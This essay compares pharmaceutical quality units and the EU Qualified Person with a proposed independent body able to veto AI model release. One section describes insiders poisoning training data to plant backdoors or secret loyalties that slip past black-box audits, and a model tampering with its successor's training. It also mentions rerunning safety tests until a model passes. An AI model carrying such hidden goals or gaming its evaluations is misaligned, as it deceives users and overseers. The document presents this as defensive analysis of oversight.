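# Independent quality units in pharmaceutical manufacturing as a precedent for AI model release

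## What is a quality unit, and why compare it with AI model release?

A quality unit is the part of a drug maker that approves or rejects a medicine's ingredients, the half-finished material and the finished product. US law requires every maker of finished medicines to have one. Its members work for the company, but they can stop it from selling something it has already paid to make. Companies that develop large AI models face a comparable decision each time they put a new model to use. They could set up a similar body inside the company, independent of the team that trains the model, with the authority to block the use of training data or the model itself rather than only advise against it. The body would be useful mainly to guard against somebody inside the company tampering with a model's goals.

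### One batch of tablets

Drug makers work in batches. *§ 210.3 Definitions*, in the US government's online text of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines a batch as a specific quantity of a drug that the maker intends to have "uniform character and quality" and produces under a single order in a single manufacturing cycle. The maker accepts or rejects each batch as a whole. Each batch has a number that should let an investigator trace its complete history, from manufacture through storage to distribution.

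Suppose a factory is making two million painkiller tablets, and drums of the active ingredient arrive. Under the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), staff check the labels and seals, give each lot a code, and place it in quarantine, where a locked cage or a flag in a computer system prevents anyone from using it before approval. They test samples against the specification, the written list of tests and limits that the ingredient must meet. The factory may rely on the supplier's analysis for purity and strength if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable, but it must run at least one test of its own to confirm that the drum holds what the label says. Production can use the lot only after the quality unit releases it.

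Workers then weigh, blend and press. The quality unit can reject the blended powder too, before it ever becomes a tablet. Staff enter each step in the batch record, the complete written history of how they made and tested this one batch. If a mixer stops halfway through, that is a deviation, meaning a departure from the approved process, and somebody must record and investigate it. The same goes for an out-of-specification result, a test result outside the limits. The finished tablets go into quarantine as well, until the quality unit has reviewed the record and the laboratory results and decided whether the company may sell the batch. That last decision is the release. (The US regulation uses the name "quality control unit", and the unit can be a single person. In the European Union a named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch before release.)

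All of this is part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required methods, facilities and controls for making medicines. American rules call it "current" good manufacturing practice (CGMP) because firms must keep up with technology. Equipment that was excellent twenty years ago may no longer be good enough.

Testing the finished tablets can catch a problem that affects a whole batch, but it can easily miss one that affects only part of it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of two million. The sample has to be small because testing destroys the tablets. If one tablet in a thousand were bad, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Under GMP, manufacturers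 therefore put much of their effort into earlier controls on ingredients, equipment, training and records.

### How the rules arose

In 1938, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned people, Congress required that new drugs be safe and that the controls used in making them be "adequate" (FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, *God, Motherhood and the Flag*, 2004). FDA did not give manufacturers a set of questions for judging whether their controls were adequate until after a second disaster.

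In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company, which Time magazine called a reputable firm, shipped about 410,000 tablets of sulfathiazole, a drug against bacterial infections. Phenobarbital, a strong sedative, had got into them by accident. According to a reference work quoted in *Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, US Deadly Events' compilation of press reports and later histories, tablets in one lot contained an average of 350 milligrams of phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole. A dose of 100 to 150 milligrams is enough to put a person to sleep. Within days a doctor complained that the pills had made a patient dangerously drowsy, and Winthrop's chemists found the mistake. The company did not tell FDA promptly, and at the end of March 1941 the agency's commissioner was still waiting for a satisfactory explanation of the delay, while hundreds of federal inspectors searched for the tablets.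 The inspectors could identify them by the batch number on the labels, MP029.

The exact number of deaths is unknown. The Journal of the American Medical Association counted 17 deaths by early April 1941 that "may have been attributable" to the tablets, and a later book gives at least 82. The often-cited figure of about 300, which Junod also uses, combines deaths with injuries. Some patients had pneumonia, which made it hard to separate the drug's effects from those of the disease. Winthrop pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding, and the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole* records a fine of $15,800.

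FDA responded with detailed controls on sulfathiazole production, first at Winthrop and then across the industry. But by its own later account, FDA had no authority to enforce good manufacturing processes before 1962. Congress supplied that authority in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law on 10 October. Section 101 makes a drug "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice.

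In this unusual sense of the word, an adulterated drug may be perfectly sound. FDA usually advises patients not to stop taking medicines from a firm that has broken the rules, because stopping could hurt them more. Yet the agency can ask a court to let it seize those medicines, or to order the firm to correct its practices, without direct evidence that any tablet is defective, so it does not have to wait for a case like Winthrop. In an early case that Junod describes, the government seized a product called Quadrisect on these grounds, and the courts upheld the seizure on appeal.

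The first GMP regulations, which FDA published on 20 June 1963, do not include a quality unit (Federal Register, 1963). They require one competent person to perform each critical step, such as weighing an ingredient, and a second person to check it. If the final quantity of drug differs significantly from what the ingredients should have yielded, and nobody can explain why, "key personnel" must hold the batch back. The regulations do not specify who those people are or whom they report to.

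The 1978 revision is more definite. It gives a quality control unit the authority to approve or reject, and that wording is still in the regulations. FDA published the revision on 29 September 1978, effective 28 March 1979, after reading some 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. The unit was probably not new to the better firms. In the preamble, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, FDA explained that many of the new provisions were practices most manufacturers already considered desirable.

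The same preamble suggests that the rules were meant to catch honest mistakes. Some commenters worried that constant checking by a second person would hurt morale. FDA answered that the checks apply to work involving human judgment, which is open to human error, and gave the example of a firm that releases a drug improperly because someone got a laboratory calculation wrong. The agency thought employees need not take the checks badly if managers explained them properly.

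### How a model comes to have hidden goals

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer's computers adjust the weights using an enormous quantity of general text until the model predicts text well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer shows it examples of good answers, or scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely (the score is the reward signal). During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and eventually picks one to put to use, which is the decision to release the model. A company can release a model internally, to its own staff and systems, well before releasing it to the public.

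A model's behaviour depends on its training data and rewards, so someone who can alter either can change how the model behaves, and a colleague reviewing the company's code may not notice. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the main routes in *AI Integrity*. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, but can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. An insider has a much better chance of succeeding, because post-training data is mostly private, insiders can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and companies that worry about poisoned data from the internet may vet their own datasets less strictly. Developers log how each checkpoint performs, so they tend to notice crude damage to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that someone will train a poisoned model separately and replace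 the real one with it.

The insider might give the model a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a coding model might leave a subtle security hole in software it writes for users whose files carry a certain marker, and write sound software for everyone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

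There is no sharp line between the two. Forethought, a research organisation, summarises that paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which describes two scales, how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and how much the model decides for itself what to do. An ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, is at the low end of both. A model that looks for chances to help its principal and decides how to do so is at the high end. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered could not yet scheme at that level but that later ones might soon. Narrow versions already exist in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted one in a model. Tests of the finished model mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found poisoned examples.

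Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely threat, behind nation-states, though the two overlap when a foreign service recruits an employee. Junior engineers have direct access to the data and the weights. Executives can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the people who review them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Those cases are decent evidence that company leaders sometimes deceive on a large scale, but they were frauds on investors, customers and regulators, and none involved a model, so they don't show how often a leader would use a model to deceive.

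### The comparison, and where it strains

Drug makers and AI companies are worth comparing because they share three features. First, both gain from releasing products. Junod writes that companies with new medicines want to reach the market quickly and stay profitable, and the same is true of companies with new models. Both also risk their reputations if they release a bad product, but Winthrop had a good reputation and still shipped the tablets. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to pay for the defences that models need.

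The second is that the buyer cannot inspect the product. A patient usually cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a tablet is safe or will work. Someone who uses a model sees its answers to their own questions, which won't reveal a backdoor that activates only for a different user. Downloading the weights is of limited help, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers.

Finally, testing the finished product misses some defects in both cases, though for different reasons. Tablets vary, and testing destroys them, so a factory can test only a few. Copies of a model are identical and testing does not use them up, so a company can test its model for as long as it likes, but it cannot try every possible input. A random sample of a hundred tablets gives a known chance of catching a known rate of defects, because bad tablets are not designed to escape testing. A company cannot calculate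 the same chance for a backdoor, because the person who plants it chooses the trigger and will choose one that the company's tests are unlikely to contain. If anything, this makes the drug makers' habit of checking ingredients and half-finished material look more useful for models than for tablets.

Another difference is that a drug batch goes unused while in quarantine, whereas an AI company may already be using an unreleased model to write its code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model with its own goals could use such work to tamper with the training of its successor. A veto that applied only to public release would come too late to prevent this.

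The biggest difference is the kind of threat. GMP developed mostly to prevent error and carelessness, though regulators also had in mind firms that knowingly cut corners. Whoever let phenobarbital into the sulfathiazole was not trying to get it past a colleague, and a competent second person checking at the right moment might well have caught it. An insider who poisons training data expects that check and prepares for it. In the worst case, the insider is the chief executive, who can replace the person checking. A drug maker also pays the salaries of the quality unit that checks it, and an AI company that copied this arrangement would copy that weakness.

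## What power does the law give the quality unit, and how independent must it be?

The main US rule on the quality unit reserves certain decisions for the unit and lets the company decide the rest of its structure, including who hires the head of the unit and whom that person reports to. If a company ignores the unit's decisions, its product becomes illegal to sell and its executives can face prosecution. European law also requires a named person to sign for each batch, and lets the authorities suspend that person.

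### The four paragraphs

The quality unit's veto comes from paragraph (a) of section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.22). The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" every ingredient, container, closure (such as a cap or stopper), half-finished material, packaging material, label and finished drug. The unit can also review production records to make sure that there were no errors or that the company fully investigated any that occurred. The word "authority" means that the unit cannot be purely advisory. If a laboratory reported its results to the factory manager, and the manager then decided what to do with the batch, the company would be breaking paragraph (a) however good the laboratory was.

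In the preamble to the 1978 regulations, FDA explained that rejecting a material only stops the company from using it for its intended purpose. The company can still rework the material, return it to the supplier, destroy it, or find another use with a different specification.

Paragraph (a) also covers drugs that a company pays a contractor to make. Some commenters in the 1970s wanted the contractor to release such drugs on its own responsibility if a certificate of analysis showed that they met the specification. FDA refused because the contractor performs a service and does not own the drugs, so the owner's quality unit has to decide whether to release them.

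Under paragraph (b), the unit must have access to adequate laboratory facilities. Without them, it would have to rely on other people's claims about what a drum contains. The company need not own the laboratory, but if it uses an outside one, it must ensure that the laboratory is qualified and does the work satisfactorily.

Paragraph (c) applies before production begins and requires the unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This may matter as much as the veto over batches, because a production manager who could loosen a specification could get a bad batch passed without overruling anyone. Commenters objected that engineers and research scientists know more about many of these documents than the quality unit does. FDA agreed that a company could let those specialists write them, but kept the unit responsible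 for making sure that the documents are appropriate and that staff follow them. Production staff may make minor adjustments to equipment without asking the unit each time, as long as they follow an adjustment procedure it has approved.

Finally, paragraph (d) requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing, and to follow them. An inspector can then compare the unit's conduct with these documents. If the unit skips a check that its procedures require, the company has broken a federal regulation even if the batch is fine.

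The quality unit can rely on experts elsewhere in the company to carry out quality functions, but it must make sure that the company has actually used them. FDA's first proposed definition would have required the unit to "perform" these functions. Companies complained that the unit would end up duplicating their engineers' work, and FDA changed "perform" to "be responsible for".

The quality unit has more freedom to refuse than to approve. Another section of the same regulations requires the company to reject a drug that fails its specifications, so the unit cannot legally approve one. But it can hold back a batch that passed every test if the batch record contains an unexplained discrepancy.

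### The US text does not order separation

Section 211.22 does not require the company to keep the quality unit separate from production. In comment 89 of the 1978 preamble, a commenter argued that management could therefore place the unit under any other part of the company, including production, and that this would be a conflict of interest. FDA disagreed, replying that the regulations do not subordinate the unit's authority to anyone, but also "do not dictate the organizational structure of a firm". They require only that the unit have "final responsibility" for certain actions.

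This narrow legal answer leaves most of the commenter's worry in place. A head of quality can have final authority over every batch and still depend on the head of production for a budget, a pay rise or a job. The head of production would clearly break the rule by reversing a rejection, but it would be much harder to identify a violation if the head of quality, with an annual review coming up, decided not to reject the batch in the first place. An AI company that copied the US text word for word could let the head of model training supervise the people who check the model.

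FDA also rejected a request that the regulations make individuals certify that specifications and control procedures were adequate. It answered that the quality unit's approval was enough and that management should decide who does what. Several companies complained that even the proposed rule interfered with their right to organise themselves. FDA replied that they could assign duties as they wished, provided "some identifiable person or unit" held those in the regulation. An FDA employee proposed requiring companies to audit their own performance. The agency saw considerable merit in the idea but left it out because only one comment had raised it and nobody had yet defined or tested what a good audit programme needed. The 1978 rules therefore gave the quality unit a great deal of authority without requiring anyone in the company to check how it was used.

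The regulations define the quality unit as any person or organizational element that the company makes responsible for quality control. In a very small operation, one person can therefore be the whole unit, as FDA confirmed in its answer to comment 93. The agency rejected the suggestion that a small business could do without quality control.

A one-person quality unit can still be separate from production if that person does only quality work. Separation is harder when the same person makes a drug and then approves it, which FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) accepts "in very limited circumstances". That person remains accountable for all the controls, and the agency recommends that another qualified person who is not involved in production periodically review the quality work. The reviewer can work for the same company.

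The same guidance is the closest thing to an American statement that makers of finished medicines should keep their quality units independent. FDA wrote that the development, manufacturing and quality units are "normally expected" to remain independent. Quality departments normally have equal standing with other departments, and a senior manager usually runs the quality system. But the guidance is not binding. FDA notes on the first page that "should" means a recommendation, and that companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. An inspector who finds the quality unit reporting to the factory manager may well become suspicious, but would still need to find a breach of the regulations.

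### Clearer wording for ingredient makers

The guideline for companies that make active ingredients, the chemicals that give a medicine its effect, is more explicit. Known as Q7, it calls for a quality unit independent of production. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry bodies agree on common technical guidelines.

In June 2015, ICH approved an official answer to the question of what the phrase meant. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the answer in *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015). According to the answer, as quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH clarifies Q7 guidance on API GMP manufacturing* (2015), the purpose is "unbiased decision making", and whoever makes the final decision, for example to release a batch, "should not have responsibilities for production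 activities".

That test looks at a person's daily duties, and it plainly bars a factory manager from signing releases. It is less clear whether the person who signs may report to the factory manager, though a company with that arrangement would have trouble calling its decisions unbiased.

There is also an oddity in how Q7 applies in the United States. FDA issued it as guidance, under the title *Q7A Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, so it is no more binding than the 2006 document. Ingredient makers have explicit words about independence that do not bind them, while makers of finished medicines have a binding regulation without the words. (The statute itself covers both. An active ingredient also counts as adulterated if its maker departs from good manufacturing practice.)

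### The European Qualified Person

Chapter 2 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice calls for a head of production and a head of quality control who are independent of each other. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) also requires a manufacturer to have the services of at least one Qualified Person.

The Qualified Person must ensure that the company made and checked each batch in accordance with the law and with the marketing authorisation, which is the licence to sell that medicine. Article 51 of the European Union's directive imposes this duty "without prejudice to his relationship with" the company, so it applies regardless of the employment contract or the boss's instructions.

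The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the same manufacturing guide, allows only a Qualified Person of the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation to certify a batch. Until it is certified, the batch stays where it is or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The Qualified Person records each certification in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years, so the authorities can find out who signed if something goes wrong later.

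The annex lists three things that the Qualified Person must personally ensure and another 21 that they may delegate to trained staff or outside firms. The three personal checks are the most formal ones: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. The Qualified Person may delegate nearly everything that bears on the quality of the medicine, including the test results, the inspections of suppliers, the completeness of the records and the investigations into anything that went wrong.

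Delegation on this scale is probably unavoidable, because a medicine may pass through factories in several countries and nobody could watch every step. The European Commission acknowledges that the Qualified Person "will need to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system", and wants them to have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. They must also know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility. Where a batch passes through several sites, several Qualified Persons can divide the responsibility in a written agreement. The Qualified Person is therefore answerable for work that other people mostly do, and even a careful one can certify a bad batch if a laboratory supplies convincing false results.

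The Qualified Person also has limited discretion to excuse deviations. After a thorough investigation, they may consider certifying a batch that meets its registered specifications despite an unexpected departure from the approved process. The company must correct the root cause, and an assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Annex 16 has no similar provision for a batch that fails its specifications.

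Even the European model does not require complete independence. The company chooses and pays the Qualified Person, and a sole proprietor with the right qualifications can personally hold the role and its veto.

### What the EU reform changes

The European Union has just replaced the 2001 directive, but the old rules will govern for some time. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 and that the new directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. The directive enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028.

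The reform keeps the Qualified Person. The Council of the EU published the agreed text in February 2026, and the law firm Crowell expected the final version to follow it closely. Under that text, the company must still have a Qualified Person permanently and continuously at its disposal. The main duties and the clause about the Qualified Person's relationship with the employer are unchanged.

The biggest addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a company finishes a medicine at smaller sites, often close to the patient, under the supervision of a central site. The central site's Qualified Person becomes responsible for supervising the smaller sites, with regular audits and visits. The Council of the EU's text requires the company to match the resources for this work to the number of sites and how busy they are. This is sensible, because a Qualified Person who oversaw many sites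 without staff would have very little time to find problems that justify a veto.

The reform also moves the qualifications for the job into an annex. According to the trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, this brings no "real relief" to companies that have to find suitable people.

### What gives the veto its force

If a manager in the United States ships a batch of tablets that the quality unit rejected, the tablets are legally adulterated, even if nothing is wrong with them. Shipping them across state lines is also a crime, and people who never handled the tablets can be held criminally liable.

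Two Supreme Court cases established how far the crime reaches. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a company that bought drugs, repackaged them and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded. He had no personal part in the shipment. The better-known case, *United States v. Park* (1975), was about food. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park about both. Park asked his staff about Baltimore, and they told him the vice president there was taking care of it. When inspectors returned, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

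Under what lawyers now call the Park doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation or correct it promptly. They do not have to prove that the executive intended the violation or even knew about it. An executive can argue that they were powerless to prevent or correct it, but that is difficult for a chief executive to argue about their own company. Park was convicted even though he had trusted a subordinate.

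This kind of law helps a quality unit because an executive gains little by arranging not to hear about problems. If the head of quality writes to the chief executive about a bad batch, the chief executive will find it harder to claim later that nothing could be done. This is the only rule here aimed at the top of the company, where an internal veto is weakest.

The penalties are milder than the doctrine suggests. A first offence without intent to defraud or mislead is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. Park paid a $250 fine. Courts have occasionally been tougher. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had carried salmonella, although the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. Such prosecutions are rare, and neither *Park* nor *DeCoster*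 involved anyone overruling a quality unit's rejection. The cases show that executives can be liable, but they are weak evidence of how often fear of liability makes an executive accept such a rejection.

The doctrine is also limited because the crime is shipping the adulterated drug, and pressuring the quality unit is not a separate offence. If the pressure works, the unit approves the batch and the paperwork looks normal. The executive can still be prosecuted, because a hidden breach makes the drug adulterated no matter who approved it, but an inspector has to find the breach first.

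In Europe, the most distinctive sanction falls on the Qualified Person, who certifies each batch. Article 52 of the European Union's directive requires member states to ensure that Qualified Persons fulfil their duties, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may also allow a Qualified Person to be suspended temporarily as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Under the Council of the EU's text of the new directive, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so someone who certifies batches for several companies could not continue at the others.

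This gives the Qualified Person a good reason to resist a manager who wants a signature by Friday, because signing would put their own career at risk. The company is also at risk, because if its only Qualified Person is suspended, it cannot release anything until it finds another.

But a sanction for signing wrongly does not protect a Qualified Person who refuses to sign. The directive does not forbid a company from dismissing that person and hiring someone more compliant. Article 46 does require the company to tell the authorities immediately if it replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly. This is a modest safeguard, since the notice comes after the replacement and the company can offer an innocent explanation, but it gives the regulator an opportunity to ask about the change. The American regulations on finished medicines have no equivalent requirement for the head of a quality unit.

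| | Who decides on a batch | Who may overrule a refusal | Who is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, finished medicines (21 CFR 211.22) | The quality unit, which can be one person. FDA normally expects independence from production, but the regulation does not order it. | Nobody in the company, though management can replace the head of the unit without telling FDA. | The company, through seizure, court orders or prosecution, and any executive who had the power to prevent the violation. |
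| US, active ingredients (ICH Q7, as guidance) | A quality unit independent of production. The person who makes the final decision should have no production duties. | Nobody in production. Q7 is not binding in itself. | The company and its responsible executives, under the same statute. |
| EU, finished medicines (Directive 2001/83/EC and Annex 16) | A named Qualified Person, who certifies each batch and may delegate most of the checks. | Nobody. The company can appoint another Qualified Person, but must tell the authorities at once if the replacement is unexpected. | The Qualified Person, through suspension or professional discipline, and the company, which can lose its manufacturing licence. |

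## How is a batch accepted or rejected?

The quality unit makes several decisions about a batch before the company can sell it. Companies commonly split this work between two groups. In FDA's 2006 description, quality control tests materials and decides whether each batch is acceptable, while quality assurance approves procedures, reviews records and conducts audits.

If each of the two million painkiller tablets in the earlier example weighs 500 milligrams, the whole batch weighs one tonne.

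### Ingredients and the production record

While the drums of active ingredient are in quarantine, the company has to decide how many to open for sampling. Section 211.84, in the eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, doesn't set a number but requires the company to consider how much the ingredient varies, how much confidence and precision it needs, and the supplier's past record. Staff should therefore open more drums from a supplier that has sent bad material before. If they need to sample a drum at the top, middle and bottom, they must test the three portions separately, since mixing them could hide a bad layer.

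The company rejects a lot that fails its specification and keeps it in quarantine. Approval can lapse if a lot is stored for a long time or exposed to heat or air. Staff may then have to retest the lot, and the quality unit has to make a new decision.

The release only does any good if the people at the scales know about it. Under the eCFR's text of the regulations, a second person examines each container that goes to production and confirms that the quality unit released the ingredient, that the weight is correct and that the label is right. (Automated weighing equipment can replace one of the two people.)

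Production staff work from a template called the master production record. It contains every ingredient and its weight, complete instructions, and the amount of product expected at each phase, with upper and lower limits. One person prepares and signs the template, and a second checks and signs it independently. Each batch record starts as an accurate copy of this template. Staff then fill in the dates, machines, ingredient lots, weights, test results, and names of the people who performed and checked each significant step.

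### Half-finished material

Section 211.110 requires the quality unit to approve or reject material during production, for example at the start or end of a significant phase. For tablets, an obvious point is the end of blending. If the active ingredient is unevenly spread through the powder, some tablets will be too strong and others too weak. It is also easier to remix the powder before it is pressed into tablets.

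The way staff take samples can hide defects in a batch. Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker that the US government took to court in 1992, sampled each drum of blended powder in nine places and then combined the nine samples. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), the judge in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey told Barr to stop combining them, because the mixture showed the drum's average strength and hid any weak or strong spots. Barr's samples were also too large. Each weighed 20 grams, the weight of forty of the tablets in the example, and the judge wanted samples about the size of three doses.

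He accepted that a company may occasionally remix a bad blend. But if it often has to, the process probably doesn't work, and that casts doubt even on the batches that passed the first time.

Once the powder becomes tablets, staff check samples for properties such as weight and how quickly the tablets break up. At the end of each phase, they also compare the amount produced with the amount expected. If one tonne of powder should make 2 million tablets but makes only 1.8 million, 100 kilograms are missing and someone has to find out where they went. Too many tablets would be at least as worrying, because something else may have got into the powder.

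### Deviations

If a mixer stops for twenty minutes halfway through a batch, US rules require staff to record and justify the deviation. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already left the factory, and must extend the investigation to any other batches that the same problem may have affected. The quality unit must approve any reprocessing of a bad batch.

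In Europe, the Qualified Person could still consider certifying the batch if it met its registered specifications and the effect of the stoppage was negligible. To judge the effect, the investigator would probably check whether the powder had separated while it stood, and would look for uneven strength in the blend and tablets.

Annex 16, from the European Commission, adds that the company should consider putting the batch into its stability programme, which tests stored medicine over time, because some damage appears only later. With biological medicines, such as vaccines, the company must consider that any deviation could affect safety unexpectedly. The provision covers only unexpected deviations, so a company cannot use it to justify a planned one. To keep working in the new way, the company may have to apply to change the medicine's licence.

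### Why testing the finished tablets is not enough

Section 211.165 requires a laboratory to determine, before a batch is released, that it meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The regulation doesn't set a sample size, but the company must write down in advance how many units it will test and how it will choose them. Its acceptance criteria must be statistically adequate.

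The samples can be very small. The US Pharmacopeia is the private organisation that sets official drug standards in the United States. Under its standard that applied in the Barr case, a laboratory tested ten tablets to check whether their strength was uniform. The batch passed if all ten contained between 85% and 115% of the intended dose and their doses did not vary too much. If one tablet fell slightly outside that range, or the variation was too large, the laboratory tested twenty more.

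Suppose a share *p* of the tablets is contaminated. The chance that one randomly chosen tablet is good is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tablets are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad tablet is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Tablets tested | Chance of finding a bad one if 1% are bad | Chance of finding a bad one if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
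| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a laboratory has to test about 3/*p* tablets to have a 95% chance of detecting contamination that affects a fraction *p* of them. Testing 3,000 would use up very little of a batch of two million but would take a lot of laboratory work, and a clean result would show only that the contamination rate was probably below one in a thousand. The batch could still contain nearly 2,000 bad tablets. If only one tablet were bad, the laboratory would have to destroy 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

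These figures are optimistic because they assume staff choose the tablets at random and the test recognises every bad one. A witness in the Barr case gave the example of quality staff who sampled the first fifty tablets off the machine, when they should have sampled the beginning, middle and end of the run. Their sample could not have shown a fault that began later in the run.

Final testing works well for catching a mistake that affects every tablet. An identity test on a single tablet would probably have caught the error in the Winthrop lot that contained phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole.

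A test also measures only the property it was designed for. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice* (1996), a proposal to amend the regulations, gives the example of a factory that changes the order in which it adds ingredients. This might change how much of the drug reaches the patient's bloodstream. A sample of the tablets could still meet the official limits for dissolving, even if they dissolved in a substantially different pattern than before.

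### Process validation

Companies deal with these limits partly by testing the process as well as the product. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish scientific evidence that the process can consistently deliver a good product. The company first designs the process using what it learned in development. It then checks that the process works reproducibly at commercial scale. Finally, it keeps collecting data during routine production, because materials, equipment and staff change.

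The company should have a high degree of assurance in the process before it sells any batch. If the process is consistent, test results from a few tablets are much stronger evidence about the millions that nobody tested.

That assurance depends on counting failing results. Companies in the early 1990s could validate a new process by making at least three consecutive batches under close control and testing them intensively. For an existing product, they could review past batches. Barr did this but left out failing results whenever a later test passed. The judge ruled that a company may exclude a result only if an investigation has traced it to a mistake by the analyst or operator. He rejected studies of only five batches, recommended twenty to thirty, and agreed that a process needed revising if 10% or more of its batches failed.

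### Record review and certification

Validation shows that the approved process works, but the quality unit needs to know that the factory followed it for each batch. Section 211.192 therefore requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's production and control records before release.

For the painkillers, the reviewer might find that nobody signed for the second weighing, or that the blending time was ten minutes short. The factory also counts the labels it issued, used and returned, and a mismatch between labels and tablets may mean that some bottles carry the wrong label. A sample of twenty tablets could miss all of these problems. But the review relies on staff having recorded what they actually did.

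In the United States, the quality unit's approval completes the release. In Europe, the Qualified Person signs to certify that every stage of the batch's manufacture fully complied with GMP and the medicine's licence. After certification, somebody has to move the batch into saleable stock, possibly at a warehouse in another country.

Annex 16 calls for physical or electronic safeguards against premature sale, which must stay in place when uncertified stock moves between sites. The Qualified Person must notify the warehouse formally and unambiguously, using a method the sites have agreed in advance, so a warehouse manager should not ship a batch on the basis of an informal phone call.

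The company can still reconsider a batch after release. US rules require it to keep reserve samples of at least twice the amount needed for most of the required tests, generally until a year after the expiry date.

### Barr Laboratories and the failing result

Barr and FDA mainly disagreed about what should happen when a laboratory result falls outside the specification. FDA inspectors had criticised Barr since at least 1989 for not investigating such results or explaining its retests. In February 1992 they listed 75 criticisms at one site and 47 at another. Barr sued in April over what it considered ad hoc regulation, and the government sued in June. Judge Alfred Wolin heard the dispute.

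The government argued that a single out-of-specification result means a batch fails unless the company can show the result is invalid. Its expert said this would apply even if one tablet failed out of a million tested. Barr replied that a batch fails only when further tests confirm the first result.

Barr had a point, because laboratories make mistakes. Suppose a sound batch has a 1% chance of failing each of twenty tests through measurement error. By the same formula as before, about 18% of sound batches would fail at least one test, and a company that threw them all away would waste a lot of good medicine.

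But a company can also use repeated testing to pass a bad batch. If the batch has only a 20% chance of passing each test, a laboratory that tests it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5). With ten tests the chance is 89%. A company that keeps the pass and discards the failures can eventually sell almost any batch. This practice is known as "testing into compliance", and the trade journal BioPharm International describes it as the most significant abuse of statistical methods in this area. An AI company could do much the same if its model's answers vary between runs, by rerunning a safety test until the model passes.

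Averaging is a less obvious way to produce a pass. When a laboratory investigation was inconclusive, Barr had two more analysts retest the sample. If both retests passed, it averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within limits. With limits of 90% to 110% of the labelled strength, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass because the average is just over 90%, even though all three results suggest that the tablets are weak.

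Wolin rejected both the government's strict rule, which he called "extreme", and Barr's procedure. He ruled that a company must begin an investigation before it retests. For a single failing result, the analyst and a supervisor together review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument. Several failing results require a full investigation that extends beyond the laboratory. The company may retest if it finds an analyst's error or cannot find the cause. If it traces the failure to production, the first result was genuine and retesting cannot correct the defect.

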